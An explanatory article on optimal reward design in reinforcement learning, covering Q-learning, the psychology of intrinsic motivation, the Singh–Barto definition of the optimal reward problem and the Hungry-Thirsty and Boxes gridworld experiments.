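# Optimal reward design: deriving an agent's reward from a fitness objective

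## Reward, fitness and two kinds of motivation

Reinforcement learning is the study of machines that learn by trial and error from a numerical score, and optimal reward design is the part of it concerned with what the score should reward. The best score often differs from a direct measure of what the designer ultimately wants. Animals are the standard illustration. Natural selection preserves the traits of animals that leave many descendants, yet very little of what an animal does in a day is aimed at having descendants. A rat eats because it is hungry. A kitten chases wool, and a monkey will work at a latch with nothing behind it. In 2006 the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels raised this puzzle about humans: if evolution selects for leaving descendants, "why do people have utility for anything else?" The computer scientist Andrew Barto names their question as part of the inspiration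 for the theory of optimal rewards. His survey, Barto (2012), *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, is a good guide to the psychology behind the theory.

An agent's fitness and its reward need not be the same. Fitness is a score for the agent's whole history. For an animal, it is roughly reproductive success, and for a machine, it is whatever the designer wants in the end. In papers, it is also called the objective, the designer's reward or the extrinsic reward. The agent's reward is the signal that the agent tries to maximise as it acts.

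### How a reinforcement learner works

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything else. For example, the agent might be a simulated rat in a corridor of three cells, with food in the right-hand cell. At each discrete time step, the rat is in some state (here, the cell it occupies) and takes an action (a step left or right). The environment then moves it to a new state, and a component called the critic emits a number, the reward. In this example the reward is 1 for reaching the food, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step. Barto explains that the component is called a critic rather than a teacher because its signal only grades what the rat did, whereas a teacher would tell the rat which way it should have gone.

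A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. In this corridor, the best policy is "always step right". The agent judges policies by their return, which is the sum of all future rewards, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, food one step away is worth 1, food two steps away 0.9 and food three steps away 0.81, so a rat that takes longer to reach the food gets a lower return.

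A value function is an estimate of return: how much discounted reward the agent can expect from a given state onwards. Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps one such estimate, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action, and corrects it after each step. In the form that Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave their simulated agents, the correction is

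Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it landed in. The maximum, taken over the actions b available in s′, is the agent's current estimate of the best it can do from there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence in the square brackets.

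Suppose every estimate starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the rat walks from the left-hand cell to the food. Its first step gives no reward and leads to a cell whose estimates are all 0, so nothing changes. Its second step reaches the food, and Q(middle, right) rises to 0.5. On the next run, the first step still gives no reward, but it now leads to a cell with an estimate of 0.5, so Q(left, right) becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Over many runs, Q(middle, right) approaches 1 and Q(left, right) approaches 0.9, as the value of the food spreads back to the left-hand cell, which contains no food.

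A rat that always took the action with the highest estimated value might settle into a poor habit and never find out that another action was better. Singh and colleagues therefore have their agents take a random action with some small probability ε, and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way, Q-learning converges on the best policy in the long run. An animal's single lifetime may be too short for that, and this limit accounts for a good deal of the case for rewards that differ from fitness.

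All this assumes the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An environment with this property, together with its states, actions and rewards, is a Markov decision process. The corridor is one example. The property would fail if the food appeared only after the rat had pressed a lever in the left-hand cell, because the rat's position would no longer be enough to predict the reward for stepping right from the middle cell. Including in the state whether the rat has pressed the lever would restore the property.

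The corridor example also illustrates a distinction that psychologists drew long before such algorithms existed. Primary reward is what the critic emits, and it isn't learned. The rat, for example, did not have to learn that food is good. Secondary reward is the reward value that something acquires because it predicts primary reward. Once Q(middle, right) is high, arriving in the middle cell reinforces the step that led there, even though the cell gives no primary reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer article by Singh, Lewis, Jonathan Sorg and colleagues, identifies the learned value function with secondary reward and warns readers not to confuse it with intrinsic reward.

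### The critic inside the organism

Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when someone acts for a separate outcome, such as a prize or a wage, and intrinsic when someone does something for its own sake. A reinforcement learner seems capable of only the extrinsic kind, because the usual diagram separates the agent from its environment and puts the critic, which produces the rewards, in the environment.

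Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reply that the diagram misleads anyone who takes the "agent" for a whole animal. The agent is only the part of the animal that learns from reward, and the rest of the animal belongs to the environment. Following a point in the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Barto, they split the environment in two. The external environment contains the food, the latch and the cage. The internal environment contains blood sugar, body temperature, memories, accumulated knowledge and the critic, which they say is "in an animal's head." The internal environment turns sensations from outside into a state and a reward signal, and the agent sends back a decision, which the muscles turn into movement. A pat on the head, for example, is an external event that becomes rewarding only when the animal's nervous system converts it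 into a reward signal.

A critic inside the head still belongs to the environment. The study notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which follow Sutton and Barto's textbook, assign to the environment anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily, even if the agent knows exactly how it works. The computation of reward defines the task, and a rat that could set the reward for the left-hand cell to 1 at will would have nothing left to learn, so that computation has to be part of the environment.

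If every reward signal arises inside the animal, then the labels "internal" and "external" cannot distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. Both kinds depend on the animal's internal state and on its environment. A monkey's interest in a puzzle depends on the puzzle, and the pull of food depends on how full the animal is. Barto describes a 1971 experiment by Mollenauer that shows how direct the internal influence can be. Hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When Mollenauer then tested them on a full stomach, they ran more slowly at once, before they could discover that the food was now less satisfying.

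Barto does give the internal environment a somewhat special role in curiosity. Whether an event is novel or surprising depends on the animal's memory, which holds what it has already seen and what it expects. But the event itself usually happens in the external environment.

### From drives to curiosity

Perhaps the two motivations differ in origin, with hunger built in and curiosity learned. Extrinsic reward would then be primary and intrinsic reward secondary, as the American psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory of the 1940s and early 1950s implies. For Hull, all motivation starts from primary drives such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. A bodily deficit creates a drive, which energises behaviour, and whatever behaviour reduces the drive becomes more likely next time. A neutral stimulus that repeatedly accompanies this reduction becomes reinforcing too. Hull's theory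 has no other way to explain behaviour, so it implies that a monkey that likes puzzles must have learned earlier in life that handling objects leads to food or safety.

Harry Harlow's experiments with rhesus monkeys were hard to reconcile with this view. In work that he and his colleagues published in 1950, the monkeys spent many hours on a complicated mechanical puzzle and learned to unlatch it without error, though they received no food or water for doing so. Harlow's group attributed this to a "manipulation drive", and one of his papers from that year seems to have been the first to use the term "intrinsic motivation". Other laboratories found that hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new, and that monkeys would press a bar to look out of a window.

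These results are strange for Hull, but they do not refute him by themselves. A learned reward can be strong, and a defender could always suppose that exploring had been rewarded in some forgotten past. Evidence about how the taste for exploration arises and how it lasts would settle the question. In Berlyne (1970), *Curiosidad y Exploracion*, the Spanish translation of a 1966 article in *Science*, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne observes that exploration appears so soon after birth that hunger, thirst, sex or fear of pain are unlikely sources for it. He cites Brennan, Ames and Moore, who found that eight-week-old babies preferred to look at a moderately complex checkerboard, while twenty-week-olds preferred one of 24 by 24 squares to simpler ones. Eyesight did not explain the change, because the younger babies could already tell the fine checkerboard from plain grey. An eight-week-old has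 been fed many times, so the timing alone does not exclude every learned association. But it is hard to see how feeding could teach a preference for a particular grain of checkerboard, especially a preference that changes with age.

Singh and colleagues present another argument alongside Berlyne's. A secondary reward fades unless it keeps occurring with the primary reward it predicts. For example, a bell that signaled food stops being rewarding if the food never comes again. The opportunity to explore, however, stays rewarding without continued pairing with a primary reward. This argument seems stronger than Berlyne's because it doesn't depend on guesses about what a newborn has had time to learn.

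Berlyne kept part of drive theory. He treated one form of curiosity as discomfort at missing information, with relief from the discomfort as the reward. On this account, curiosity works rather like hunger but doesn't derive from it. In preliminary experiments, replacing a blurred picture with a sharp version of the same picture reinforced a key press better than replacing it with a sharp picture of something else. Berlyne distinguished this form of curiosity from exploration by an animal that is merely under-stimulated and looks for variety of any sort.

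In an influential 1959 paper, Robert White argued that adding curiosity and manipulation to the list of drives would broaden the idea of a drive until it meant nothing. A monkey that leaves a puzzle alone develops no deficit in its bodily tissues. Exploration tails off, with no equivalent of the meal that ends hunger. And an exploring animal seeks out novelty, whereas under Hull's principle it should act to reduce the urge. White preferred to group these urges together as a need to deal effectively with one's surroundings, and he called what they produce competence. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace the idea to Robert Woodworth, who in 1918 wrote of a native tendency to be active and to explore, and of the pleasure of being a cause.

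Dember, Earl and Paradise suggested that such behaviour keeps shifting to new stimuli because familiarity makes a stimulus simpler to the animal, so the level of complexity it prefers gradually rises. In 1957 they put rats in a figure-eight runway where the stripes on one loop made a more changeable pattern, to a running rat, than the stripes on the other. Rats that first preferred the plainer loop later spent most of their time in the more complex one, while rats that first preferred the complex loop rarely switched to the plainer one. Several modern curiosity bonuses for machines draw on this idea, directly or indirectly.

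### Intrinsic reward as primary reward

Everyone in this dispute accepted that exploration is useful, since an animal that knows its territory finds food sooner and escapes faster. They disagreed over whether an animal explores because exploring has benefited it in its own lifetime or because it benefited its ancestors. Singh and colleagues think most of the evidence favours the second explanation. They conclude that, in reinforcement learning terms, intrinsic reward is primary reward, present in the critic from the start of life alongside the reward for eating. Like any primary reward, it can give rise to secondary ones. For example, a monkey that enjoys puzzles may come to enjoy the sight of the box they arrive in. Barto allows that learned reward may also drive some behaviour we would call intrinsically motivated, but such behaviour does not require it.

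If neither location nor origin makes a reward intrinsic, some other criterion is needed. Barto and Şimşek had earlier proposed that extrinsic reward is specific to one problem, such as winning at backgammon, while intrinsic reward helps with learning a wide class of problems. This division is workable for engineers but fits animals less well, because eating is useful in every environment an animal is likely to meet, yet food is the textbook example of an extrinsic reward. Barto's later view, which he shares with Singh and colleagues, draws no sharp line between the two. Rewards differ in how directly the behaviour they encourage leads to evolutionary success. Eating contributes fairly directly, while play contributes through a much longer and less certain chain of causes, which is why its benefits are so hard to see.

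On this view, primary reward relates to fitness much as secondary reward relates to primary reward. A good early move in backgammon earns no primary reward when it is made, but a value function learned within the program's lifetime can credit the move immediately, because positions like the one it creates tend to lead to wins. Similarly, selection can make exploring immediately rewarding because, over many generations, animals that explored tended to leave more descendants.

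Two papers from 1991 anticipated parts of this. Jürgen Schmidhuber built artificial curiosity by giving an ordinary reinforcement learner a special reward, on the principle that the mechanism for pursuing normal goals would also work for curiosity. David Ackley and Michael Littman used simulated evolution to shape the evaluation functions from which their agents learned. Singh and colleagues object that what evolved was secondary reward, which they would leave each agent to learn for itself, and that the work had no general theory of what makes a reward good.

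## The optimal reward problem and what follows from its definition

Evolution can build a taste for exploring into an animal, and an engineer can build one into a machine. Which tastes are worth building in? Singh and colleagues turned this question into a definition in 2009, at first only in words. Their longer article of 2010 gives it as a formula. With M for an environment, it reads

r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} 𝔼_{M ∼ P} 𝔼_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩} [ F(h) ]

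In the formula, A(r) is an agent A with r as its reward. Its lifetime in an environment M produces a history h, the full record of what it observed and did, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. Chance affects both the environment and the agent's random exploration, so the inner expectation 𝔼 averages fitness over the histories that could occur in M. The outer expectation averages over environments drawn from a distribution P. The arg max picks the optimal reward, which is the one in the allowed set R with the highest average fitness. The optimal reward problem is to find it.

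In a longer version of the three-cell corridor example, the rat lives for 1,000 steps, and new food appears after each meal. The food is always at the right-hand end in half of the possible corridors and always at the left-hand end in the other half. Fitness is the number of pieces of food the rat eats. For each candidate reward, a designer puts newborn rats with that reward into many randomly chosen corridors and averages their fitness.

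### The four inputs

The agent A includes every detail of how it learns, such as its algorithm, state representation, learning rate and discount factor. Fitness itself is not discounted, so a piece of food that the rat eats late in life counts as much towards its fitness as one it eats early. Because the formula contains A, an optimal reward is optimal for a particular agent, and a rat that learns faster may do better with a different reward.

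The set R contains the candidate rewards. Singh and colleagues require that the agent's internal machinery be able to represent these rewards and that R include the fitness-based reward, whose total over a lifetime equals the fitness of that lifetime. If fitness is the number of children, the fitness-based reward is 1 at each birth and 0 at every other step. Jonathan Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), gives the example of a chess program whose designer cares only about winning. The fitness-based reward is positive for a win and negative for a loss, while another reward in the set might also be positive for taking the opponent's queen. In the 2009 version, a reward could depend only on the agent's current state. The 2010 version allows it to depend on the whole history, which a reward for novelty requires.

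The distribution P gives the probability of each environment the agent may face. The 2009 version required these to be Markov decision processes. The 2010 version also allows environments in which the agent's latest observation leaves out important information. Sorg uses a single environment and points out that this loses no generality, since a distribution over environments is equivalent to one environment that begins by choosing among them at random.

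The fitness function F can score a history by any rule, and Sorg allows for a designer who values things the agent cannot observe. But the problem takes F as given, so its definition doesn't help a designer who has chosen the wrong F. For example, the designer of a self-driving car may realise only when the car drives along the hard shoulder that F should have penalised this. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) make the same point in *Strong Mitigation* when they distinguish the problem from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour.

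The definition is still in use. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that use language models to write rewards, states the problem in almost the same form, except that F scores the trained policy. In the 2010 version, F scores the agent's whole life, so every mistake the rat makes while learning lowers its fitness. A reward that produces an excellent policy after a long period of poor performance could therefore do well under the newer version and badly under the older one.

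### Two nested searches

The formula contains one search inside another. The outer search is for a good reward, and it takes evolution many generations or an engineer many simulated lifetimes. The inner search is the agent's learning, which starts over in each life.

In the corridor, a reward for standing in the right-hand cell would help in half of the worlds and do harm in the other half, so the outer search is unlikely to select it. A reward for eating helps in all of them. A small reward for entering a cell that the rat has not visited recently may also help in all of them, because it stops a newborn rat from dithering in the middle. No reward of this kind can specify which end has the food, so the rat has to learn that for itself. It stores what it learns in its value estimates. Q(middle, right) rises in worlds with food on the right, and Q(middle, left) rises in worlds with food on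 the left.

Singh and colleagues propose, as a general hypothesis, that the optimal reward should capture what stays the same across environments, while the learned value function should capture what is particular to one of them. The agent's make-up also stays the same, so the reward can adapt to the agent's weaknesses, such as a tendency to stop exploring too soon. If they are right, a single outer search should produce both rewards for food, which every environment contains, and rewards for play, which prepares the agent for many environments. They do not commit to a particular method for the outer search, and their argument does not require the best possible reward, only that some rewards do better than others.

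### Why the optimal reward never does worse

Write J(r) for the average fitness that the agent achieves with reward r, which is the double expectation in the formula, and r_F for the fitness-based reward. By definition, J(r*) ≥ J(r) for every r in R. Since r_F is in R, it follows that

J(r*) ≥ J(r_F)

The proof relies only on the fact that the best item in a set is at least as good as any other item in it, so it needs no assumptions about learning or evolution. Sorg notes that the guarantee holds even if the agent adds up its rewards differently from the designer, for example by discounting them. However, the guarantee requires r_F to be in R. If R contained only rewards for sitting still, the best of them could easily do worse than a plain reward for food.

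Such a simple proof cannot establish very much. It concerns an average over environments, so a rat with a taste for novelty may still do worse than a rat without one in a world where both are born beside the food. It also concerns the true optimum, whereas a real search tests each reward on a limited number of simulated lives, and a poor reward can look good after a few lucky ones. Most importantly, the proof doesn't show how large the gain is, and it may be zero. The 2010 article claims that the optimal reward will "in general" outperform the fitness-based one, but the formula implies only that it never does worse on average.

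Bratman and colleagues use the term weak mitigation for cases where the optimal reward does strictly better than the fitness-based one. Strong mitigation is a harder test, which requires that searching for a better reward improve fitness more than using the same computation for something else, such as planning further ahead. Neither follows from the definition, so both need experiments.

The formula also doesn't limit how far the optimal reward can depart from the designer's preferences. In one of Sorg's simulations, a fish is worth 1 to the designer and a worm 0.04. The agent can eat worms straight away or learn to use them as bait. For lives of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward gives a positive value to eating worms and heavily penalises eating fish, because the agent has time to learn to fish but not to catch enough fish to make learning worthwhile.

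### Which agents can gain

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) compare six agents in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* to work out when a reward other than the fitness-based one can help. They separate an agent's reward from its other settings, such as how far ahead it plans or how fast it learns. The designer can leave these settings as they are, choose the best that the available computing power allows, or choose the best with no limit on computing power. In each case, the agent can have either the fitness-based reward or the best reward in the set.

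| | Settings fixed in advance | Best settings within the designer's means | Best settings without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | A: conventional agent | B: best conventional agent | C: unbounded agent with the fitness-based reward |
| Best reward in the set | D: conventional agent with a better reward | E: boundedly optimal agent | F: unbounded agent with the best reward |

Each move right or down in the table gives the designer more options without taking any away, so it cannot lower the expected fitness. If ≤ means "does no better than", then A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F and B ≤ E. B and D have no fixed order, because whether tuning the settings or changing the reward helps more may depend on the agent.

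Their main conjecture is that E does strictly better than B in many environments, so that a good reward makes up for some of the loss from limited computing power. Finding the best settings is usually impractical, so their experiments compare A with an approximation of D. One could therefore object that the designer might have obtained the same gain by tuning the settings of A. They acknowledge that the comparison becomes more accurate as the settings of A improve.

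An unbounded agent gains nothing from a different reward. The unlimited column allows every possible mapping from histories to actions, so agent C already follows one with the highest expected fitness. Agent F's behavior is also one of these mappings, so F cannot do better than C. By the ordering above, F cannot do worse either, so the two have equal expected fitness.

An unbounded agent may start without knowing where the food is, but it explores exactly as much as the information is worth in future meals. It may therefore look curious without having any reward for curiosity. A rat that learns by Q-learning and takes the occasional random step cannot calculate what information is worth, and a reward for novelty can be a rough substitute for that calculation.

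Agent C must also add up its rewards the way fitness does. Suppose fitness counts the pieces of food, and the rat must choose between one piece a step away and two pieces ten steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the near piece is worth 1 to the rat and the two distant pieces together are worth only 2 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.77, so even a perfect planner would choose the single piece. The discount factor is itself a limitation here, and a larger reward for the distant food would compensate for it.

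The 2010 paper states its conjecture of no difference for agents E and F, which is almost certainly a misprint for C and F. Its reason is that unbounded agents can already do as well as possible with the fitness-based reward, but E is bounded. If E and F were always equal, the right reward would make up for any limitation. The paper also places E no higher than C, which the ordering guarantees only if C and F are equal. Sorg's thesis, which uses different letters for the agents, states that the two unbounded ones perform equally well. Bratman and colleagues list the same result: when the agent is unlimited relative to its environment, the optimal reward and the fitness-based reward achieve the same fitness. So the more computing power a designer has, the less there is to gain from a different reward.

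### Rewards that dictate behaviour

Agent E resembles the older idea of a bounded-optimal agent, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian define in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) as the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. Such a program need not have a reward, so a designer could search for a good program directly. Sorg replies that searching for a good reward instead loses no generality, because a suitable reward can make a planning agent behave in any way. He relies on a theorem from Sorg, Singh and Lewis, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, which also reveals a difficulty for the definition.

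The theorem concerns an agent that plans with a model of its environment. T(o′|o, a) is the probability, according to the model, that the agent will observe o′ after it observes o and takes action a. The agent works out the value of each action from the equation

Q(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ Σ_{o′} T(o′|o, a) max_{a′} Q(o′, a′)

Now suppose the designer wants the agent to act on some other set of scores, C(o, a), which can be anything. The designer gives it the reward

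R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ_{o′} T(o′|o, a) max_{a′} C(o′, a′)

Replacing Q with C on the right-hand side of the first equation leaves only C(o, a), because the reward subtracts exactly the future value that planning adds. C therefore solves the agent's equation. When γ is below 1, this solution is unique, so the agent's planning must reproduce C.

The model can even be wrong. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer wants stepping right from the left-hand cell to score 1. The highest score is 1 in the left-hand cell and 2 in the middle cell. If the rat correctly expects to arrive in the middle cell, the reward for this step is 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. Planning adds 1.8, which gives the intended score of 1. If the rat wrongly expects to stay where it is, the reward is 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. Planning adds 0.9, and the score is again 1. The error cancels because the reward and the plan use the same model.

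Sorg's thesis gives a simpler example, in which the reward is 0 for the action that a chosen policy prescribes and −1 for any other. An agent that looks even one step ahead will follow the policy, whatever it believes about the environment. In contrast, an agent given a reward of 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere has to work out how to reach the goal.

The optimal reward problem becomes trivial if rewards can dictate behaviour. If R contains every possible table of rewards, an optimal reward may be just a list of instructions for the best policy. We would learn nothing from it about hunger or curiosity, and the agent would have nothing left to learn. The designer would also have to know the best behaviour already, but people usually build learning agents because they don't know it. Sorg acknowledges that a designer could move all of the agent's computation into its reward function in this way,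 and that a full account should include the computation that the reward requires.

The table also needs an entry for every observation-action pair. Even a six-by-six grid with four possible moves requires 144 entries. If each entry could take ten values, there would be 10¹⁴⁴ reward functions to search.

Variety among environments helps to rule out such solutions. If the food may be at either end of the corridor and the rat cannot see it, no table that gives one fixed step for each cell will work in both cases. But variety isn't enough if the reward can depend on the agent's history. The policy "go right, and turn back if there is no food" works in both cases, and Sorg notes that the theorem extends easily to such policies. His coin-toss argument leads to the same conclusion, because any range of environments amounts to one larger environment with its own best policy.

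The set of rewards therefore needs limits too. Sorg remarks that the problem could have been called the "constrained optimal reward problem". In one experiment, Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on a few features, such as whether the agent is hungry, but not on its location, so no reward in that set can simply direct the agent to the food. Sorg argues that rewards also tend to transfer well between environments, because the agent uses its model of each new environment to turn the reward into behaviour. A fixed policy does not adjust in this way when walls move, for example.

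However, these limits make the answer depend on how the designer chose the set of rewards. A search can find a reward for novelty only if the set includes one. The informative part of the result is the weight the search gives to novelty, which shows whether the best reward encourages exploration, penalises it or ignores it, and how much exploration counts relative to food.

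## Two gridworld searches that found rewards for play and for drinking

In 2009 Singh and colleagues tested their definition in two small simulated worlds, Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes. They kept each set of reward functions small enough to try every one. In both worlds, the winning function rewarded something that adds nothing to fitness by itself, which was drinking in Hungry-Thirsty and opening boxes in Boxes.

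### Hungry-Thirsty

The world is a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms of nine cells, with gaps between them. The agent can try to move north, south, east or west, but some moves fail and leave it in place. Food is in one corner and water in another. The two corners are chosen at random for each life and stay fixed throughout it, which gives twelve possible layouts.

The agent can also eat when it is at the food and drink when it is at the water. Its fitness increases by 1 on each step when it is not hungry, and a meal keeps hunger away for exactly one step, so fitness is in effect the number of meals. Drinking does not add to fitness directly, but eating fails while the agent is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 on every step, so an agent that reaches the food in time can eat about ten times before it has to go back for water.

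How hard this is depends on the layout. Booth, Knox and colleagues later reused this world in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, with the food and water 5 steps apart in the easiest layouts and 16 steps apart in the hardest. The chance that thirst has not returned is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, after 5 steps and about 0.19 after 16.

Singh and colleagues used the Q-learning agent described earlier, with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent's state included its location, its hunger and its thirst, but its reward could depend only on hunger and thirst. Each candidate reward was therefore just four numbers between −1 and 1. There were 3,240 candidates, and a life lasted 75,000 steps. Each candidate was scored with whichever learning rate and probability of random steps suited it best, so a reward could not lose merely because the agent's settings favoured another. The best reward was this:

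| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most because the agent is hungry nearly all the time. The difference between its two entries, 0.04, is the thirst penalty, the extra reward the agent loses on each thirsty step. A fitness-based reward does not depend on thirst, so its penalty is zero. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one had a positive thirst penalty, and fitness peaked sharply at 0.04. Chance could explain a single winner among 3,240 candidates, but it is unlikely to explain why all the better rewards had positive penalties. The bottom row matters less. The agent is fed and thirsty only when thirst happens to return just as it eats, so the value of 1.0 for that state does not mean that the reward favors thirst in general.

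Rewarding drinking too much lowers fitness because the agent stops leaving the water. Under the best reward, each step at the water gives −0.01, so the agent has a reason to leave. If being hungry but not thirsty gave 0.5 instead, the agent could stand at the water, drink on every step and collect that reward each time. A meal usually gives no more than 0.5, and it requires a walk.

A large penalty does similar harm even when every hungry state has a negative value. With a penalty of 0.4, the agent would lose 0.41 on each thirsty step and about 6.6 on a thirsty walk of 16 steps back to the water, compared with 0.8 for the same walk under the best reward. Staying near the water would often be the better choice. The simulated lives fit this account. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst for far longer than the best reward did, but the agent then ate too rarely.

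People make the same mistake when they choose rewards by hand. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to choose the four reward values for a version of this world. One participant set a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to drink forever. Another set 0.5 for that state and 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty. This worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but when they were in opposite corners, the best policy was again to stay at the water.

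The agent still has to learn the route to the water. In one life that Singh and colleagues illustrate, the agent ended up walking back and forth between food and water. It had so little experience of the other rooms that its policy there remained mostly random.

### Boxes

The second world uses the same grid, with a box in each of two corners, so there are six possible layouts. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, when the food escapes. The agent therefore has to eat on the step right after opening the box. An open box closes with probability 0.1 on each step, and it then contains food again. Each meal adds 1 to fitness.

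Here the reward could depend on the agent's hunger and on the state of the two boxes, and the search covered 54,000 candidates. Singh and colleagues ran it under two conditions. In the constant condition, a life lasted 10,000 steps and every closed box contained food. In the step condition, a life lasted 20,000 steps and there was no food at all for the first 10,000. They intended the step condition as an extreme form of childhood, in which an animal can play but nothing it does yet affects its fitness. Their 2010 article gives the best rewards:

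| State of agent and boxes | Constant: best reward | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best reward | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
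| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the step condition, the best reward gives a hungry agent −0.05 per step, but only −0.01 on a step when a box is half-open. During the half of its life without food, the best the agent can do is open a box. If it wanders into a corner and happens to open one, its estimate for opening the box rises above its estimates for the other actions there. This value then spreads back through the rooms, as the value of food did in the corridor.

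By step 10,000 the agent knows where the boxes are, how to reach them and how to open them. When food appears, it has little left to learn except when to eat, and its fitness rises at a nearly constant rate from then on.

With the fitness-based reward, the agent loses 0.01 of reward at every step of the first half, whatever it does. It may well open some boxes, but it has no reason to prefer opening them. From step 10,000 onwards, it has to learn that opening a box leads to food, so its fitness rises slowly at first.

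The two agents also learn different habits. With the fitness-based reward, the agent mostly stays near one box, waits for it to close, then opens it and eats again. With the best reward, it runs back and forth between the boxes and eats from both. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, while the walk between boxes averages less than ten steps across the six layouts, so running back and forth yields more food in most of them. The closing probability was chosen to give this result.

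The rewards in the table may explain this habit. In the constant condition, the reward for eating is 0.7 if the other box is open and 0.3 if it is closed. An agent that stays at one box leaves the other closed, so it gets 0.3. It gets 0.7 only if it has opened the other box recently.

The reward for open boxes, like the reward for water, can be set too high. Some rewards kept both boxes open more often than the best one did, but the agents did not take the time to eat.

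### Exploration from negative rewards

Part of the gain in both worlds may come from the way a negative reward for hunger makes the agent explore, rather than from anything specific to water or boxes. The agents start with all their value estimates very close to 0. If each hungry step gives a reward of −0.05, the estimate for any action the agent tries soon falls below 0, while the estimates for untried actions stay where they started. Because the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, it moves on to the untried ones. Such starting estimates are called optimistic because they are higher than the returns the agent gets at first.

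If the agent gets zero reward when hungry and a positive reward only for eating, its value estimates for tried and untried actions are much the same until its first meal. Until then, it depends largely on its occasional random steps to find food. Subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change which policy is best in these unending worlds, but it can change how quickly an agent finds that policy.

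Singh and colleagues at least partly separated this effect from the others by comparing three classes of reward. A simple fitness-based reward is positive when the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. A general fitness-based reward can take any value for being fed and any value for being hungry, so the value for hunger can be negative. Rewards in the third class can also depend on whether the agent is thirsty or whether boxes are open.

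The best simple reward did very poorly in Hungry-Thirsty and much worse than the overall best reward in Boxes. The paper says this is presumably because the simple reward lacks optimistic estimates. The general fitness-based reward is a fairer comparison, and the best one in Boxes gave hunger a negative reward. The overall best reward still did better in both worlds, so a uniform penalty for hunger cannot explain the whole gain.

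But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rewarding the agent for boxes. In the step condition, the best reward penalizes most hungry steps five times as heavily as the best fitness-based reward does, so it also pushes the agent harder to explore. The learning rate and the probability of random steps were adjusted for each reward, but the starting estimates were not. A designer could keep the fitness-based reward and start every estimate high instead, but we don't know how much of the gap that would close.

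A later search gives some reason to think exploration matters a lot. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards in a modified Hungry-Thirsty world, training each agent for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps. With Q-learning and the same discount factor of 0.99, the best reward gave −0.05 in both hungry states and 0.5 in both fed states. This is a fitness-based reward with a penalty for hunger and none for thirst.

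This result does not refute the original one. These agents had 400,000 steps of practice instead of 75,000, and each reward's score was an average over only ten agents, so rewards with similar scores could easily have ranked in a different order. Water was just as necessary for eating in both versions, so whether rewarding drinking helps must also depend on something else, such as how long the agent has to learn.

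Small changes in the agent can also reorder the rewards and alter which one is best. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In a smaller test of 107 rewards, the reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise came first for both PPO and A2C, two algorithms that train neural networks.

### Chosen features and the meaning of play

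Singh and colleagues also chose the features by hand. In Boxes, the reward could depend only on hunger and the state of the boxes. They say they included the state of the boxes so that a reward could encourage playing with them, and picked the candidate values after some experience with this world. Any winning reward that wasn't fitness-based therefore had to treat some box states differently from others.

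The search could still have given half-open boxes no special value, or a lower one, so the direction and size of their reward are findings. But we can't tell from the experiment whether a search over a hundred features, most of them useless, would have picked out the boxes. Comparing the three classes of reward doesn't help, because they all use the same few features.

It also doesn't settle whether the agent's behaviour is play. A kitten gets no food from playing with a ball of wool, whereas this agent has to open a box before every meal, and the meal comes on the next step. The reward doesn't depend on novelty either, since it is as large for the thousandth opening as for the first. One could more modestly call it a reward for a subgoal.

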